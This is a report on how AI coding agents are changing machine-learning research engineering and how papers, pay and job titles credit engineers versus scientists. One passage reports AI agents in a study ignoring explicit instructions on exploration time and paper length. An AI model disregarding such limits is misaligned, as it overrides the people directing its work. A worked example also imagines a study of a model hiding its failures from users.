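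AI is also getting better at engineering so quickly that its mistakes today are a poor guide to the ones it will make next year. Clark, citing METR, says that in 2022 AI had about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 30 seconds, and that by 2026 it had the same chance with a task that would take about 12 hours. Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on a wide range of practical tasks, called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". It also reported that someone at OpenAI had called Astra an automated research intern, a more modest description because interns need supervision.

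At the end of 2026, the evidence best fits a mix of the first two views. Code has become much less scarce, but people who can tell whether the code and the results are right have not, and some of those people are engineers. The third view is a forecast, and the results in mathematics make it hard to dismiss. A team hiring for the next year can reasonably plan around the first two views, but someone choosing a five-year training path should give the forecast much more weight.

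### Junior engineers

Junior engineers have the most to lose, because AI is best at the well-defined tasks that teams used to give them. They also learned from those tasks. Daniel Ziegler prepared for OpenAI in 2018 by spending days rebuilding each algorithm until it nearly matched the published version. A newcomer who asks an agent for the same algorithm skips that debugging and so may never learn what a subtle error looks like. If everyone does this, the field could run short of expert reviewers in a few years, as it already has of senior researchers who can supervise.

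Rebuilding a few algorithms by hand is therefore probably still worthwhile as training, though not as proof that someone is employable. Checking an agent's write-up against its logs for repeated runs, odd limits or missing data would also be useful practice for newcomers. Junior engineers can also move towards the scientist's side of the job, because trying out a question of their own takes much less work than it used to. They will then need to show employers that they can choose and interpret experiments, which is harder to demonstrate in a coding test.

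### Scientists who build alone

Scientists gain more immediately. A scientist who could previously write only a prompting script can now ask an agent to train comparison models or record activations. In the earlier comparison of specialists and hybrids, 12 short cycles took a scientist and an engineer 84 days, including 24 days of hand-offs. If an agent did the engineer's share at the same speed and needed no hand-off, the project would take 60 days, compared with 72 for the hybrid.

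But giving work to an agent is still a hand-off. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. An agent told to save money might cache a model's first reply and reuse it nine times, just as an engineer who didn't know the hypothesis might. The hand-off is quicker, so the scientist can correct mistakes sooner, but only after noticing them. The scientist still needs to know enough engineering to ask where the replies came from.

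AI will also take longer to automate some engineering work. Epoch AI's list of running tasks includes keeping large clusters of chips working and fixing training runs that go wrong. Fixing four rented machines isn't much evidence that an agent can do this for thousands of chips, where a mistake could ruin a run that costs millions of dollars. Platform engineers therefore look safer for now than engineers who write code for small experiments.

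A scientist who builds alone with a coding agent also loses a colleague who would have read the code. If an engineer spends two days on a project checking the code instead of writing it, the team gives up some of the time it saved, but someone other than the scientist and the agent will have checked how the result was produced.

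## How do machine learning papers credit engineering work?

Many machine learning papers don't explain who did what, so readers have to guess from the order of the names, the symbols next to them and the acknowledgements. An engineer might prevent a serious mistake in a paper by spending two days checking an agent's code, but readers may never learn that anyone checked it.

### Author lists

*Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) describes the usual order of authors in data visualisation and human-computer interaction (HCI) papers. The first author typically did the most work, the last author supervised, and everyone else is listed in between, usually in decreasing order of contribution. Many machine learning papers follow the same custom. But some authors list themselves alphabetically, and others alphabetise only the names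 in the middle, so readers can't always tell which system a paper uses.

| Convention | What a reader can infer | What it hides about engineering |
|---|---|---|
| First and last place | Who probably did the most, and who supervised | Whether the first author mostly had ideas or mostly wrote code |
| Equal-contribution mark | Which authors share a rank | Whether they did the same kind of work |
| "Core contributor" label | Whose work the team considers essential | What that work was |
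| Alphabetical list | Who took part | How much each person did, and of what kind |
| Team or company as author | Which organisation stands behind the paper | Every individual, unless there is a separate list |
| Acknowledgements | Who helped without becoming an author | Often what the help was, and how long it took |

People who mainly did engineering are sometimes listed as first author, as on the GPT-3 paper and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but readers need the contribution statement to know this. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) points out that other papers rarely mention or cite software, so the people who write it seldom get much credit for it.

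### The footnote in "Attention Is All You Need"

A few sentences about who did what can add a lot to an author list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. A footnote in a June 2017 version stated only that the eight authors had contributed equally and were listed in random order.

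The conference version of "Attention Is All You Need" has a much longer footnote describing who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, with self-attention, which connects every position in a text directly to every other. Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main mathematical components. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and implemented the first models, and Niki Parmar built, tuned and tested a great many variants. Llion Jones was responsible for the first codebase and also tried out new variants. Lukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new software library that replaced that codebase.

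The June footnote didn't reveal that three of the eight authors had built the shared software. Vaswani and colleagues also credit the new library with greatly improving their results and speeding up the research, which is a stronger statement about the value of engineering than most papers contain. People still cite the paper as "Vaswani et al." because a random draw put Vaswani's name first.

### Four formats from one laboratory

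A footnote like this is manageable for eight people but would be very long for sixty. In little more than two years, Ai2 has tried several formats for crediting the larger teams behind its Olmo family of open language models.

The first paper, *OLMo* (2024), thanks a group of teammates and "the entire IT team" in its acknowledgements for help with the website, design, communications, budgeting and other support. The group includes Sam Skjonsberg, Michael Schmitz and Michael Wilson, but the acknowledgements don't specify which of these things each of them did.

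*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) groups its authors by their main role. Eighteen people appear under base model development, "including training and data curation". This heading could cover both someone who wrote the training code and someone who chose the documents.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists its 67 authors under nine narrower headings, with some people under several. The heading for setting up and supporting the computing infrastructure has five names, including Skjonsberg, Schmitz and Wilson, who had moved from the acknowledgements to the author list. Ai2's rule for this paper was that anyone who contributed directly to the models, related artefacts or their release would be an author.

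The author list has three blocks, although the title page describes the authors as sorted alphabetically: 30 core contributors, then 31 other authors, then six senior people whose listed work is mostly advice and strategy. The sorting is by first name, so Allyson Ettinger comes first. All five infrastructure people are in the second block. Ai2 reserves the core label for "sustained, significant contributions critical to the success" of the project.

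It's hard to judge from outside whether the five should have been called core contributors. Training and evaluating the largest reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, including time lost to crashes. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, a day with the whole cluster idle would have wasted about $49,000, so keeping it running clearly mattered. But the five may have been supporting many projects at once and spent little time on this one. The label isn't reserved for people who train models, either. Taira Anderson, another teammate thanked in 2024, is a core contributor to Olmo 3 and is listed only under mentorship, advice, programme management and strategy.

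Four of the other headings combine infrastructure with methods or experiments, as in "evaluation methodology and infrastructure". Those headings may accurately describe a team of people who do both research and engineering, but they don't show who designed a test and who implemented it.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) instead describes each person's work in a sentence or two. The Olmo 3 paper listed Tyler Romero under three of the mixed headings. *Olmo Hybrid* specifies that Romero ran all the stages of training the base model, made training faster, and wrote code that splits long texts across chips. It also credits Romero with improving the numerical correctness of the model's version in vLLM, a program for generating replies quickly, so readers know whom to ask about a mismatch between the training and generation software.

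The same statement credits Caia Costello of Lambda, Ai2's partner on the project, with work that includes real-time support during training. This work is fairly close to what the infrastructure group did for Olmo 3, but it is described in enough detail for a reader to see how it helped. Free-text descriptions aren't always this detailed. The statement says only that Jacob Morrison contributed to post-training with a focus on supervised fine-tuning, which could cover many kinds of work.

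### CRediT's 14 roles

Free text is also hard to compare across papers, and CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, is meant to fix that. Five of its 14 roles cover the research itself: Conceptualization, Methodology, Investigation, Formal analysis and Validation. Four cover what the research uses or produces: Software, Data curation, Resources and Visualization. Three cover running the project: Supervision, Project administration and Funding acquisition. The last two cover writing the first draft and reviewing and editing it. CRediT came into wide use from 2015 and became a formal American standard in 2022.

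*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) defines each role and gives examples. Software covers designing, writing, testing and maintaining code, as well as managing digital infrastructure. Resources covers providing materials, instruments and computing. Methodology covers designing methods and creating models. The table applies these definitions to engineering tasks from earlier sections, though another team could reasonably classify the tasks differently.

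| Task | Likely CRediT role |
|---|---|
| Splitting an autoencoder across several chips | Software |
| Keeping a cluster running | Resources or Software |
| Proposing a new sparsity penalty | Methodology |
| Removing ambiguous questions from a dataset | Data curation |
| Sending a million prompts to 15 models | Investigation |
| Finding that a result came from a cache | Validation |
| Building pages for viewing features | Software or Visualization |

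Engineering work could therefore appear under at least six roles. Counting only "Software" would miss part of it, including some of the work that most affects whether a result is right. The Software role also covers both an afternoon spent on a plotting script and a year spent on a training system. Teams can add whether a person led or supported a role, but that doesn't describe the task.

Solen and colleagues report that 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text available in a prominent database used CRediT. Hosseini and colleagues name the database, Dimensions, and count 848,841 articles, preprints and conference papers that used CRediT, which implies that about 3.8 million had full text available. Both groups took the figure from Liz Allen, Veronique Kiermer and two co-authors, and Allen and Kiermer also co-wrote the Hosseini paper, so the second report isn't independent confirmation.

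The original analysis is in a 2025 preprint. Solen and colleagues' reference combines the preprint's title with the details of a short comment that the same four people published in *Nature*. NISO, the standards body that hosts CRediT, lists the two separately in its *Table of CRediT roles & examples*. In a group review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the reviewers warn that papers with searchable full text may not be typical of all papers. They also point out that two of the preprint's authors are affiliated with Digital Science, which runs Dimensions and was involved in introducing CRediT.

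The share in machine learning is probably well below 22.5%. The publishers with the most CRediT papers are Elsevier, MDPI, Springer Nature and Frontiers, which mainly run journals, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose authors had support from MATS, is one exception. It includes a grid of all 14 roles for its 11 authors.

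### Solen, Willett and McNutt's survey

For their August 2026 paper, Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers to pick a recent paper they had co-written and describe what each author did, first in their own words and then with CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles. Some found the list useful because it reminded them of work they had forgotten. Others found it too detailed, too broad or a poor fit for their field.

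The clearest complaint was about the Visualization role, which means making a paper's figures and so confuses people who study visualisation. More seriously, CRediT has no role for design, so researchers who had designed a new interface, or given feedback on one, had to record this under Software or Resources. Safety teams would have a similar problem with evaluations, because the conceptual decisions people make while coding a test would probably be recorded under Software too.

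Another worry was that readers would judge people by how many roles they had. A person who supplied the one idea that made a project possible might have a single role, while a colleague who helped a little with everything had eight. Participants also thought readers might transfer their prejudices from author positions to roles, and value some kinds of work more than others.

People with less secure positions were especially keen on contribution statements. One participant had written down their own contributions to argue for first authorship of a paper. Another was doubtful, because advisers have the final say on authorship and can dispute a list of roles as easily as the order of names. Junior authors may also feel pressure to credit a supervisor with more than the supervisor did. Several participants saw writing the statements as another chore.

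Solen and colleagues recommend that conferences and journals in their field encourage contribution statements without requiring them, offer flexible templates, and exempt the statements from page limits. Their evidence is limited. They recruited 21 people through McNutt's recent collaborators and those people's contacts, and Willett took part in the survey before joining as an author. A sample recruited this way can't show how common any opinion is. The complaints about fit are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the definitions.

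A team whose leader takes too much credit is unlikely to volunteer a contribution statement, which is a reasonable objection to keeping statements voluntary. But requiring one might not help much, because the same leader would probably control its contents.

The survey also raised a question about AI agents that Solen and colleagues left open. If an agent writes the code, the person who supervised it can still claim the Software role without having read all of the code. A short note on what the agent wrote and who checked it would give readers more information than the role does.

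### One project in three formats

Suppose four people study whether a model hides its failures from users. Asha, a scientist, chooses the question, designs the test, analyses the results and writes the first draft. Ben, an engineer, writes the test software and runs it. The first run appears to show 90 cases of hiding, but Ben discovers that a time limit cut off the model's reply in 30 of them. He and Asha then rewrite the scoring rule. Carla, a platform engineer, spends three weeks adapting a shared system so that the model can run code safely, and never sees the results. Dmitri, who leads the team, gets the computing budget, meets the others once a week and edits the paper.

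The author list would probably be Asha, Ben, Carla, Dmitri. A reader would correctly guess that Asha did the most work and Dmitri supervised. But the list is also alphabetical, so the reader couldn't be sure that the order reflects their roles. The list doesn't show that Ben and Carla are engineers or that Ben removed a third of the apparent cases.

With CRediT, the same project might look like this.

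| Author | Roles |
|---|---|
| Asha | Conceptualization, Methodology, Formal analysis, Writing – original draft |
| Ben | Software, Investigation, Methodology, Validation |
| Carla | Software, Resources |
| Dmitri | Funding acquisition, Supervision, Writing – review & editing |

The engineering is now visible, and so is Ben's help with the method. But Ben and Carla are both credited with "Software", although Ben's code determined what counted as hiding and Carla's had nothing to do with the hypothesis. Dmitri has more roles than Carla, who may well have spent more time on the project. "Validation" could refer to Ben's discovery or to a routine test.

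A free-text statement could be more specific:

> Asha proposed the question, designed the test, analysed the results and wrote the first draft. Ben wrote the test software and ran all experiments. He found that a time limit had caused 30 of the 90 apparent cases, and he and Asha then rewrote the scoring rule. Carla adapted the shared system for running the model's code and did not take part in the analysis. Dmitri obtained the computing budget, advised weekly and edited the paper.

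From this version, a reader can learn whom to ask about the scoring rule and whom to ask about the system that ran the code. A prospective employer can also learn that Ben catches errors that matter. However, somebody has to remember the time limit when the paper is ready, perhaps a year later. If Asha writes the statement alone and forgets it, the statement will be no more informative than the CRediT version. Keeping notes during the project would help.

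### Conference and journal rules

The main machine learning conferences leave most of these choices to authors. As of 2025, ICLR's paper template had an optional heading for author contributions. NeurIPS required a checklist on topics such as reproducibility, computing resources and ethics, and ICML required a statement about the work's wider impact, but neither required authors to state who did what. Because submissions are anonymous, a contribution statement normally appears only after acceptance and can't affect the reviewers' decision.

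None of the three seems to have a detailed test for authorship, so Asha's team could list Carla, who worked only on infrastructure, as an author or just thank her. CRediT describes contributions and deliberately doesn't define authorship, so it wouldn't settle the question. A company that publishes a paper on its own website, as Anthropic did with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, doesn't have to follow any conference's rules.

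The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is much stricter. Under its rules, an author must meet four conditions:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- help to draft the paper or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the work, by making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated

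Building infrastructure alone is therefore not enough for authorship. Carla could arguably meet the first condition, because the team needed her changes to collect its data, but somebody who only kept a general-purpose cluster running probably couldn't. Carla would then have to review the draft, approve it and accept responsibility. The committee also wants everyone who meets the first condition to have a chance to meet the others, so Asha shouldn't exclude Carla by never showing her the draft.

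### How broad should authorship be?

One of Solen and colleagues' participants had worked in film, where everyone gets a credit, and thought research should do the same because "It costs nothing to give credit". But adding names can hurt the other authors if employers give less attention to each name on a long list. Still, authorship matters a lot to an engineer's career, and an acknowledgement is a weak substitute.

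Another participant's test was "would this paper have happened in this form without this person?" Carla passes easily, but the test is too broad, because the people who maintain PyTorch also pass, and perhaps the engineers who designed the chips. A minimum number of hours is easier to apply. One participant would accept undergraduates who had written code or labelled data for more than ten hours, as long as the team used their work. But hours are a poor measure of importance, since Ben might have found the time-limit problem in twenty minutes.

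The strongest reason to keep author lists short is that authors are responsible for a paper's claims. An author who hasn't seen the results can't defend those claims, and their name may suggest that one more person has checked them. On a paper with 67 authors, or one of the particle physics papers with thousands, each author can assume that someone else did the checking. This matters for safety papers because companies and governments may rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

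Responsibility can also be a reason to list engineers as authors. Suppose the shared system Carla built turns out to have been showing the model a hint about the test. If Carla is only in the acknowledgements, Asha has to answer for software she didn't write and may not understand. Readers would know who can investigate if Carla were an author and the contribution statement explained what she built.

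A broad author list therefore seems defensible if it comes with a statement of what each person did and, ideally, which parts each person checked. Without that statement, adding Carla gives her some credit but doesn't help readers judge whether the results are sound. The ICMJE's second condition is useful even for teams that don't have to follow it. Reading the draft might take Carla an afternoon, and she may be the only person who would notice that the paper describes her system incorrectly.

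## Do engineers get less credit and standing than scientists?

Whether Carla becomes an author depends on her team. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, by Eva Maxfield Brown, Isaac Slaughter and Nicholas Weber, examines how often teams leave such people out by comparing the names on papers with the names of the people who wrote the code. It pairs 138,596 papers with public GitHub repositories (shared folders that hold code and its history). About 94% of the pairs came from Papers with Code, a site that connected preprints, mostly in machine learning, to their software.

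### Code contributors who are not authors

The difficult step was working out which GitHub accounts belonged to which authors, since people often use nicknames or initials there. Two reviewers independently labelled 2,999 pairs, each an author and an account, as the same person or different people. Brown, Slaughter and Weber then trained a language model on labelled pairs. When the model declared a match, it was right 93.8% of the time (its precision), and it found 95% of the real matches (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

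F1 = 2 × 0.938 × 0.95 / (0.938 + 0.95) = 0.944

The main analysis covered 19,900 papers that had three to 11 authors, at least one citation, and a repository that nobody had changed more than 90 days after publication. In 28.6% of these papers, at least one contributor to the repository didn't match any author.

That figure overstates how much credit is missing. The researchers looked up a random 200 of the unmatched people by hand. They judged that 39% weren't authors and that 30.5% were authors whom the model had failed to recognise. The other 30.5% had profiles too sparse to tell. Even a model with a high F1 score can easily produce this many errors, because all the authors it misses end up in the unmatched group. Suppose 100 authors and ten non-authors wrote code. If the model misses five of the authors, 15 people are unmatched, and a third of them are authors.

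If those 200 people are typical, which Brown, Slaughter and Weber do not assume, roughly 11% to 20% of the papers had a contributor who wasn't an author. The lower figure counts only people confirmed not to be authors, and the higher one adds all the unclear cases. Both are a little low because some papers had several unmatched contributors. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, because many of the unclear accounts owned the paper's repository, and a repository's owner is quite likely to be an author.

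Some of the real outsiders may have done very little. About 78% of them had changed code and not just documentation, but even the top quarter made only about 11% of the commits (saved changes) in their repositories, which could be a week of hard work or a few small repairs. Joining after publication explains less, because the 90-day rule removed any project that people were still changing after that. The rule also removed software that a team maintains for years, where a dedicated engineer may be most at risk of going uncredited.

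The data can also miss contributors. If three people write the code and one uploads it, the data don't record the other two, and the researchers suspect this happens most to junior staff.

Among first authors, 69.8% had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. The typical paper had only one author who coded, and these percentages imply that about two-thirds of coding authors were first authors. So the person who writes most of the code often already has the best place on the author list. Those who lose out are more likely to be the second or third coder, or someone like Carla.

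### Frequent coders and the h-index

Brown, Slaughter and Weber found that researchers who coded had a lower h-index than those who never did, after adjusting for how many papers each had published. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities often use this number to judge careers, though it has well-known faults. It was 27.3% lower for researchers who coded for fewer than half of their papers, 53.5% lower for those who coded for at least half, and 62.1% lower for those who coded for every paper.

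The gap looks quite different when people are compared only with others who usually have the same place on the author list.

| Usual place on the author list | Coded for under half of their papers | Coded for all of their papers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9% higher | 21.6% lower |
| Middle | 26.6% lower | 52.9% lower |
| Last | 13.1% lower | 45.7% lower |

Coding probably didn't cause most of the original gap. First authors tend to be students and junior researchers, who do much of the coding and haven't had time to collect citations, while last authors tend to run the group. Comparing all coders with all non-coders therefore partly compares junior researchers with senior ones. Among first authors, the gap for constant coders falls from 62.1% to 21.6%, and occasional coders are ahead of non-coders.

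Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret. The researchers adjusted for the number of publications and, in separate analyses, for field, author position and type of article, but not for how many years someone had been publishing. Success could also reduce coding, since a scientist whose papers do well takes on students and stops writing the software. Someone with only three papers in the data counts as a constant coder if they coded for all three, whatever they did on the rest of their work. The researchers recommend following the same people over many years, which would help to separate these explanations.

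The result is still worth taking seriously. If a programmer spends a year on a tool that other people's papers use without citing, that year adds nothing to the programmer's h-index. This mechanism is plausible and fits the data, but the data don't show how large the effect is.

### Open repositories and closed laboratories

The study is more useful here than the biomedical evidence on contribution statements because most of the papers it covers come from a source close to AI research. But it doesn't cover private repositories, where large laboratories usually keep the code for their main experiments. When a company releases code, one employee may upload a cleaned-up copy without the record of who wrote what.

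The limit of 11 authors also excluded the projects where engineers specialise most. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with 26 authors, and Olmo 3, with 67, would not have qualified. Someone who keeps a cluster running may also never touch a paper's repository. So the study is decent evidence about small machine learning teams that share their code, but little evidence about platform engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI.

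Research engineers at companies depend less on citations than academics do. An engineer might not care about their h-index, but would care about salary, promotion and whether colleagues take their objections seriously.

### Doctorates and pay

About half of the technical staff at Anthropic have a doctorate, according to its careers page, and some never went to college. The company doesn't say whether those with doctorates are more likely to lead projects, which would be a better test of standing.

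Salary is easier to compare. American employers must tell the Department of Labor what they will pay foreign staff on H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* collects the company's 2026 filings. Nearly all the technical jobs are titled "member of technical staff", but most add a role in brackets. The table gives the base salaries for the main roles.

| Role in brackets | Positions | Median | Maximum |
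|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineering | 22 | $380,000 | $555,000 |
| Research and AI systems | 75 | $370,000 | $530,000 |
| Research scientist | 188 | $360,000 | $685,000 |
| Research engineer | 84 | $335,000 | $530,000 |
| None given | 174 | $310,000 | $650,000 |
| Software engineer | 411 | $255,000 | $490,000 |
| AI systems engineer | 187 | $252,500 | $460,000 |

The median research scientist at OpenAI earns about 7% more than the median research engineer. This is weak evidence that OpenAI values the role itself more highly, because scientists may have more experience, which the filings don't record. The difference is larger at the top. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*, which draws on *Business Insider*'s reading of visa filings, shows the same pattern, with research engineers at $210,000 to $460,000 and research scientists at $245,000 to $685,000.

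A much bigger gap separates research engineers from software engineers, who earn $80,000 less at the median. If there is a difference in status at OpenAI, it seems to be between people who work on research and everyone else. Platform engineers on safety teams could fall on either side, depending on their job title.

The equivalent figures for Anthropic are nearly useless here. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* lists 63 research engineers in 2025 with a median salary of $215,000, well below the $315,000 for members of technical staff. But it also lists 62 recruiters, 62 people in finance and strategy, and 62 in data science. Counts this similar look like one batch of paperwork covering a list of possible jobs, and probably don't describe 63 actual research engineers.

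Base salaries also leave out most of what Anthropic spends on staff. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts staff costs at $107,000 per worker a month, or almost $1.3 million a year. The median base salary in the company's 2025 visa filings was $280,000. Shares presumably account for much of the difference, but there is no public breakdown of who gets them. Scientists and engineers with the same salary could have very different holdings.

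### The title "member of technical staff"

OpenAI's bracketed roles are slightly odd, because the shared title was meant to avoid such labels. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. The brackets may be there for the government, which sets a minimum wage for each occupation, but pay also differs between the roles.

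The title "member of the technical staff" is much older than the AI companies. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, was using it by the 1960s, when Noll worked there (*Memories*, 2015). The professional staff had four grades, from lowest to highest: technical aid, senior technical aid, associate member of the technical staff, and member of the technical staff. Scientists and engineers shared the top grade, and even the president of Bell Labs used the title.

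Bell Labs played down doctorates as well. Most members in the research area had one and most engineers in development didn't, but people used "Doctor" only for the president and the vice president in charge of research. The company also wanted what this report calls hybrids. Members did their own laboratory work and recorded their own data so that the person responsible for an experiment would notice anything strange.

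OpenAI had adopted the title "member of technical staff" by 2017. Ellis' *OPENAI, INC. H1B Salaries* lists ten positions that year, all with that plain title and a base salary of $120,000. By 2026, the salaries of people with the title ranged from $170,000 to $685,000.

The number of people in the United States with the title has risen by almost 50% since 2023, according to Revelio Labs, a company that analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles. Revelio estimates that 30% of staff at OpenAI, 33% at Anthropic and 75% at the newer Thinking Machines Lab have the title, as reported in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* (Dunham, 2026). These estimates are rough because people write their own LinkedIn profiles.

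Employers use the title "member of technical staff" in different ways. Oracle and other older technology companies usually put a grade in front, as in "principal member of technical staff". Amazon's AI laboratory adds a speciality and sometimes a qualification, so one vacancy is for "Applied Science (New PhD)" and another is for machine learning engineering. Adding a speciality gives up most of what Brockman wanted from the title.

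### Does a shared title remove rank?

The argument for a shared title is that if one person's job is officially to have ideas and another's is to build things, the builder may keep quiet in meetings about a flaw in the idea, and the scientist may feel that reading the code is somebody else's work. With one title, neither has an official reason to hold back. People can also move between research and engineering without asking for a transfer. Dunham's source at Revelio Labs, the economist Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, thinks the laboratories want this.

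Senior people do seem willing to take the title "member of technical staff". Peter Bailis left his job as chief technology officer of Workday, a business software company with about 18,000 employees, to become one at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*. Reworked argues that people were wrong to see his move as a step down. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, also gave up his role as Anthropic's chief product officer to join its technical staff.

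These cases show that the title isn't a mark of low status, but not that everyone who holds it has equal standing. Everyone at Anthropic presumably knows who Krieger is, while a new graduate with the same title has no such reputation.

The objection is that rank continues where people can't see it, and Bell Labs is the best-documented example. According to Noll, the department heads in each division met every year to rank all their members of technical staff by merit. They argued over the order and sent a rough list to the director, who settled the final ranking. Managers then compared the ranking with salaries, and anyone who ranked high on merit but low on pay would get a large raise. Noll handed in a list of accomplishments each year and had no idea at the time what happened to it.

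Under this system, department heads favoured their own people, and a quarrel between two heads could hurt the staff of both. The accomplishments that counted included papers, talks, patents and internal technical reports. An engineer could produce all of these, but someone who mainly kept other people's equipment working would have had less to list. Some directors made the secrecy easier to bear by explaining the process openly to their staff, and an independent employee organisation helped by collecting salary figures anonymously and publishing them every year.

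Bell Labs later added a grade to the title. The American Institute of Physics lists the physicist Gabriel Aeppli as having been both a "Member" and a "Distinguished Member" of the Bell Labs technical staff.

There is less evidence from AI companies, but it supports the same conclusion. Wilkie-Rogers told Dunham he had heard from people at Anthropic that employees there still have internal levels and pay bands. That is second-hand, but Anthropic's advertisement for a "Staff Research Engineer" supports it, since "staff" is a standard grade above "senior" in the software industry. xAI hires members of technical staff into what it calls a flat structure, but its advertisement also promises leadership to people who show initiative and consistently do excellent work, so someone must judge who qualifies.

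Separating seniority from role resolves much of this disagreement. A shared title can stop "scientist" from automatically outranking "engineer", but it was never likely to abolish seniority, and Bell Labs had plenty of it. The title seems to have put scientists and engineers on equal footing in the top grade at Bell Labs, while moving the status divide further down. Managers there counted a technical aid as a fraction of a member when they calculated a department's size. At OpenAI, the remaining pay gap between scientists and research engineers is small, which is roughly what we would expect if the shared title worked, though nobody knows what the gap would have been with separate titles.

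Hiding rank has a drawback for newcomers. Suppose Ben, the engineer who found the time-limit error, joined the team last month. He can't tell from anyone's title whether the person dismissing his objection is another beginner or someone who will help set his salary. If levels were public, he would know, but he might also be less willing to speak.

### Who leads projects and who presents them

Anthropic tells applicants that engineers have as much input into its direction as anyone else. An earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team*, said that engineers were authors on all of the company's papers and often first authors. Outsiders can't easily check this because engineers and scientists share a title, so they can't tell from a list of names who the engineers are.

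Contribution statements provide a little evidence. Tom Henighan, who led the Claude 3 Sonnet project, came from the engineering side, with credits for infrastructure and algorithms but none for the scientific results. On GPT-3, engineers were listed first, but Dario Amodei designed and led the research. Public speaking about the work may favour the scientific side slightly more. Batson, who gave the August 2026 talk on interpretability, was credited only for results in 2024, while Ameisen, who explained the 2025 project on a podcast, was credited for both engineering and results. Four people at two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and there doesn't seem to be a proper count.

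Brockman is the obvious example of an engineer at the very top. He dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe and became its chief technology officer before helping to found OpenAI. In September 2026, he was the public face of the launch of OpenAI's model Astra, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, in a guide to who holds power at the company, notes that he still spends most of his time writing code. But a founder can shape his own job, so Brockman's career is weak evidence about the prospects of an engineer who joins now.

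### Do engineers have the stronger market position?

Some people would say that this complaint is out of date, since good engineers can command very high salaries. Nguyen (2025) reports in *What top US tech firms pay their employees* that Anthropic paid research engineers up to $690,000 in base salary, when OpenAI paid its technical staff up to $530,000. Engineers also have more job options. OpenAI's 2026 filings cover 411 software engineers and 188 research scientists, and an engineer who wants to leave AI can work at almost any technology company.

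The $690,000 is a maximum, though, and could be one person's salary. It also comes from Anthropic's 2025 visa filings, the same kind of record that contains the suspicious batch of job titles. At OpenAI, a scientist has the highest salary, and software engineers, for whom there are so many openings, are among the lowest-paid technical staff. A company can have many vacancies because it needs a lot of people, even if it doesn't badly need any one of them.

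Competition seems fiercest for scientists. Fortune (2026) describes a contest over fewer than 1,000 research scientists who can build the most advanced language models. Tim Tully, a venture capitalist, told the magazine that one employee's share grants at a late-stage startup could be worth $2 million to $4 million. In 2025, Meta offered researchers at rival companies up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

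It isn't clear whether the people AI companies pay the most are scientists or engineers. Fortune describes them as people who can *build* the best models, and the story about Meta has "top AI engineers" in its headline but "researchers" in its text. Most likely, companies pay the most for people who can do both jobs at the largest scale, and journalists use the two words interchangeably. That would fit the shortage of people who can do both, and it would be no evidence that companies value either specialism more.

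AI-written code could weaken engineers' position, but research engineers' pay shows no sign of that yet. Another collection of visa records, *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists ten research engineers in 2025 with an average salary of $324,000, compared with the median of $335,000 for 84 research engineers in 2026. Comparing an average for ten people with a median for 84 is crude and could miss a modest fall.

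High pay also doesn't replace credit. An engineer who spends three years on Anthropic's internal tools might leave with a lot of money, no papers, and a title that new graduates also have. A former colleague could tell the next employer how good the work was. A scientist who left after three years could also point to published papers.

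## How have other sciences treated technicians and instrument builders?

An engineer who leaves a job after three years with no papers has an old problem. By the 17th century, scientists were paying people to build and run their experiments and mostly leaving them out of the published record. Practices now vary widely between fields. In particle physics, the people who build an instrument are normally authors of every paper that uses it.

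### Robert Boyle's assistants

Robert Boyle, a rich aristocrat who helped to found experimental science, made his name in 1660 with an air pump. It drew the air out of a glass globe so that people could watch what happened to a flame or an animal inside. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) describes how Boyle's paid assistants operated the pump, tended the furnaces, distilled chemicals and wrote down what they saw, sometimes when Boyle wasn't there. Boyle often wrote that he had done an experiment when he had ordered someone else to do it, and he seldom named that person.

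There were exceptions. Boyle credited Robert Hooke, who got the pump to work after a London instrument maker had failed. For Boyle's 1680 book of pump experiments, Denis Papin designed apparatus, ran the experiments and wrote much of the account. Boyle admitted this in the preface, but the title page named only him. Under medical journals' current rules, Papin would have a strong claim to be an author.

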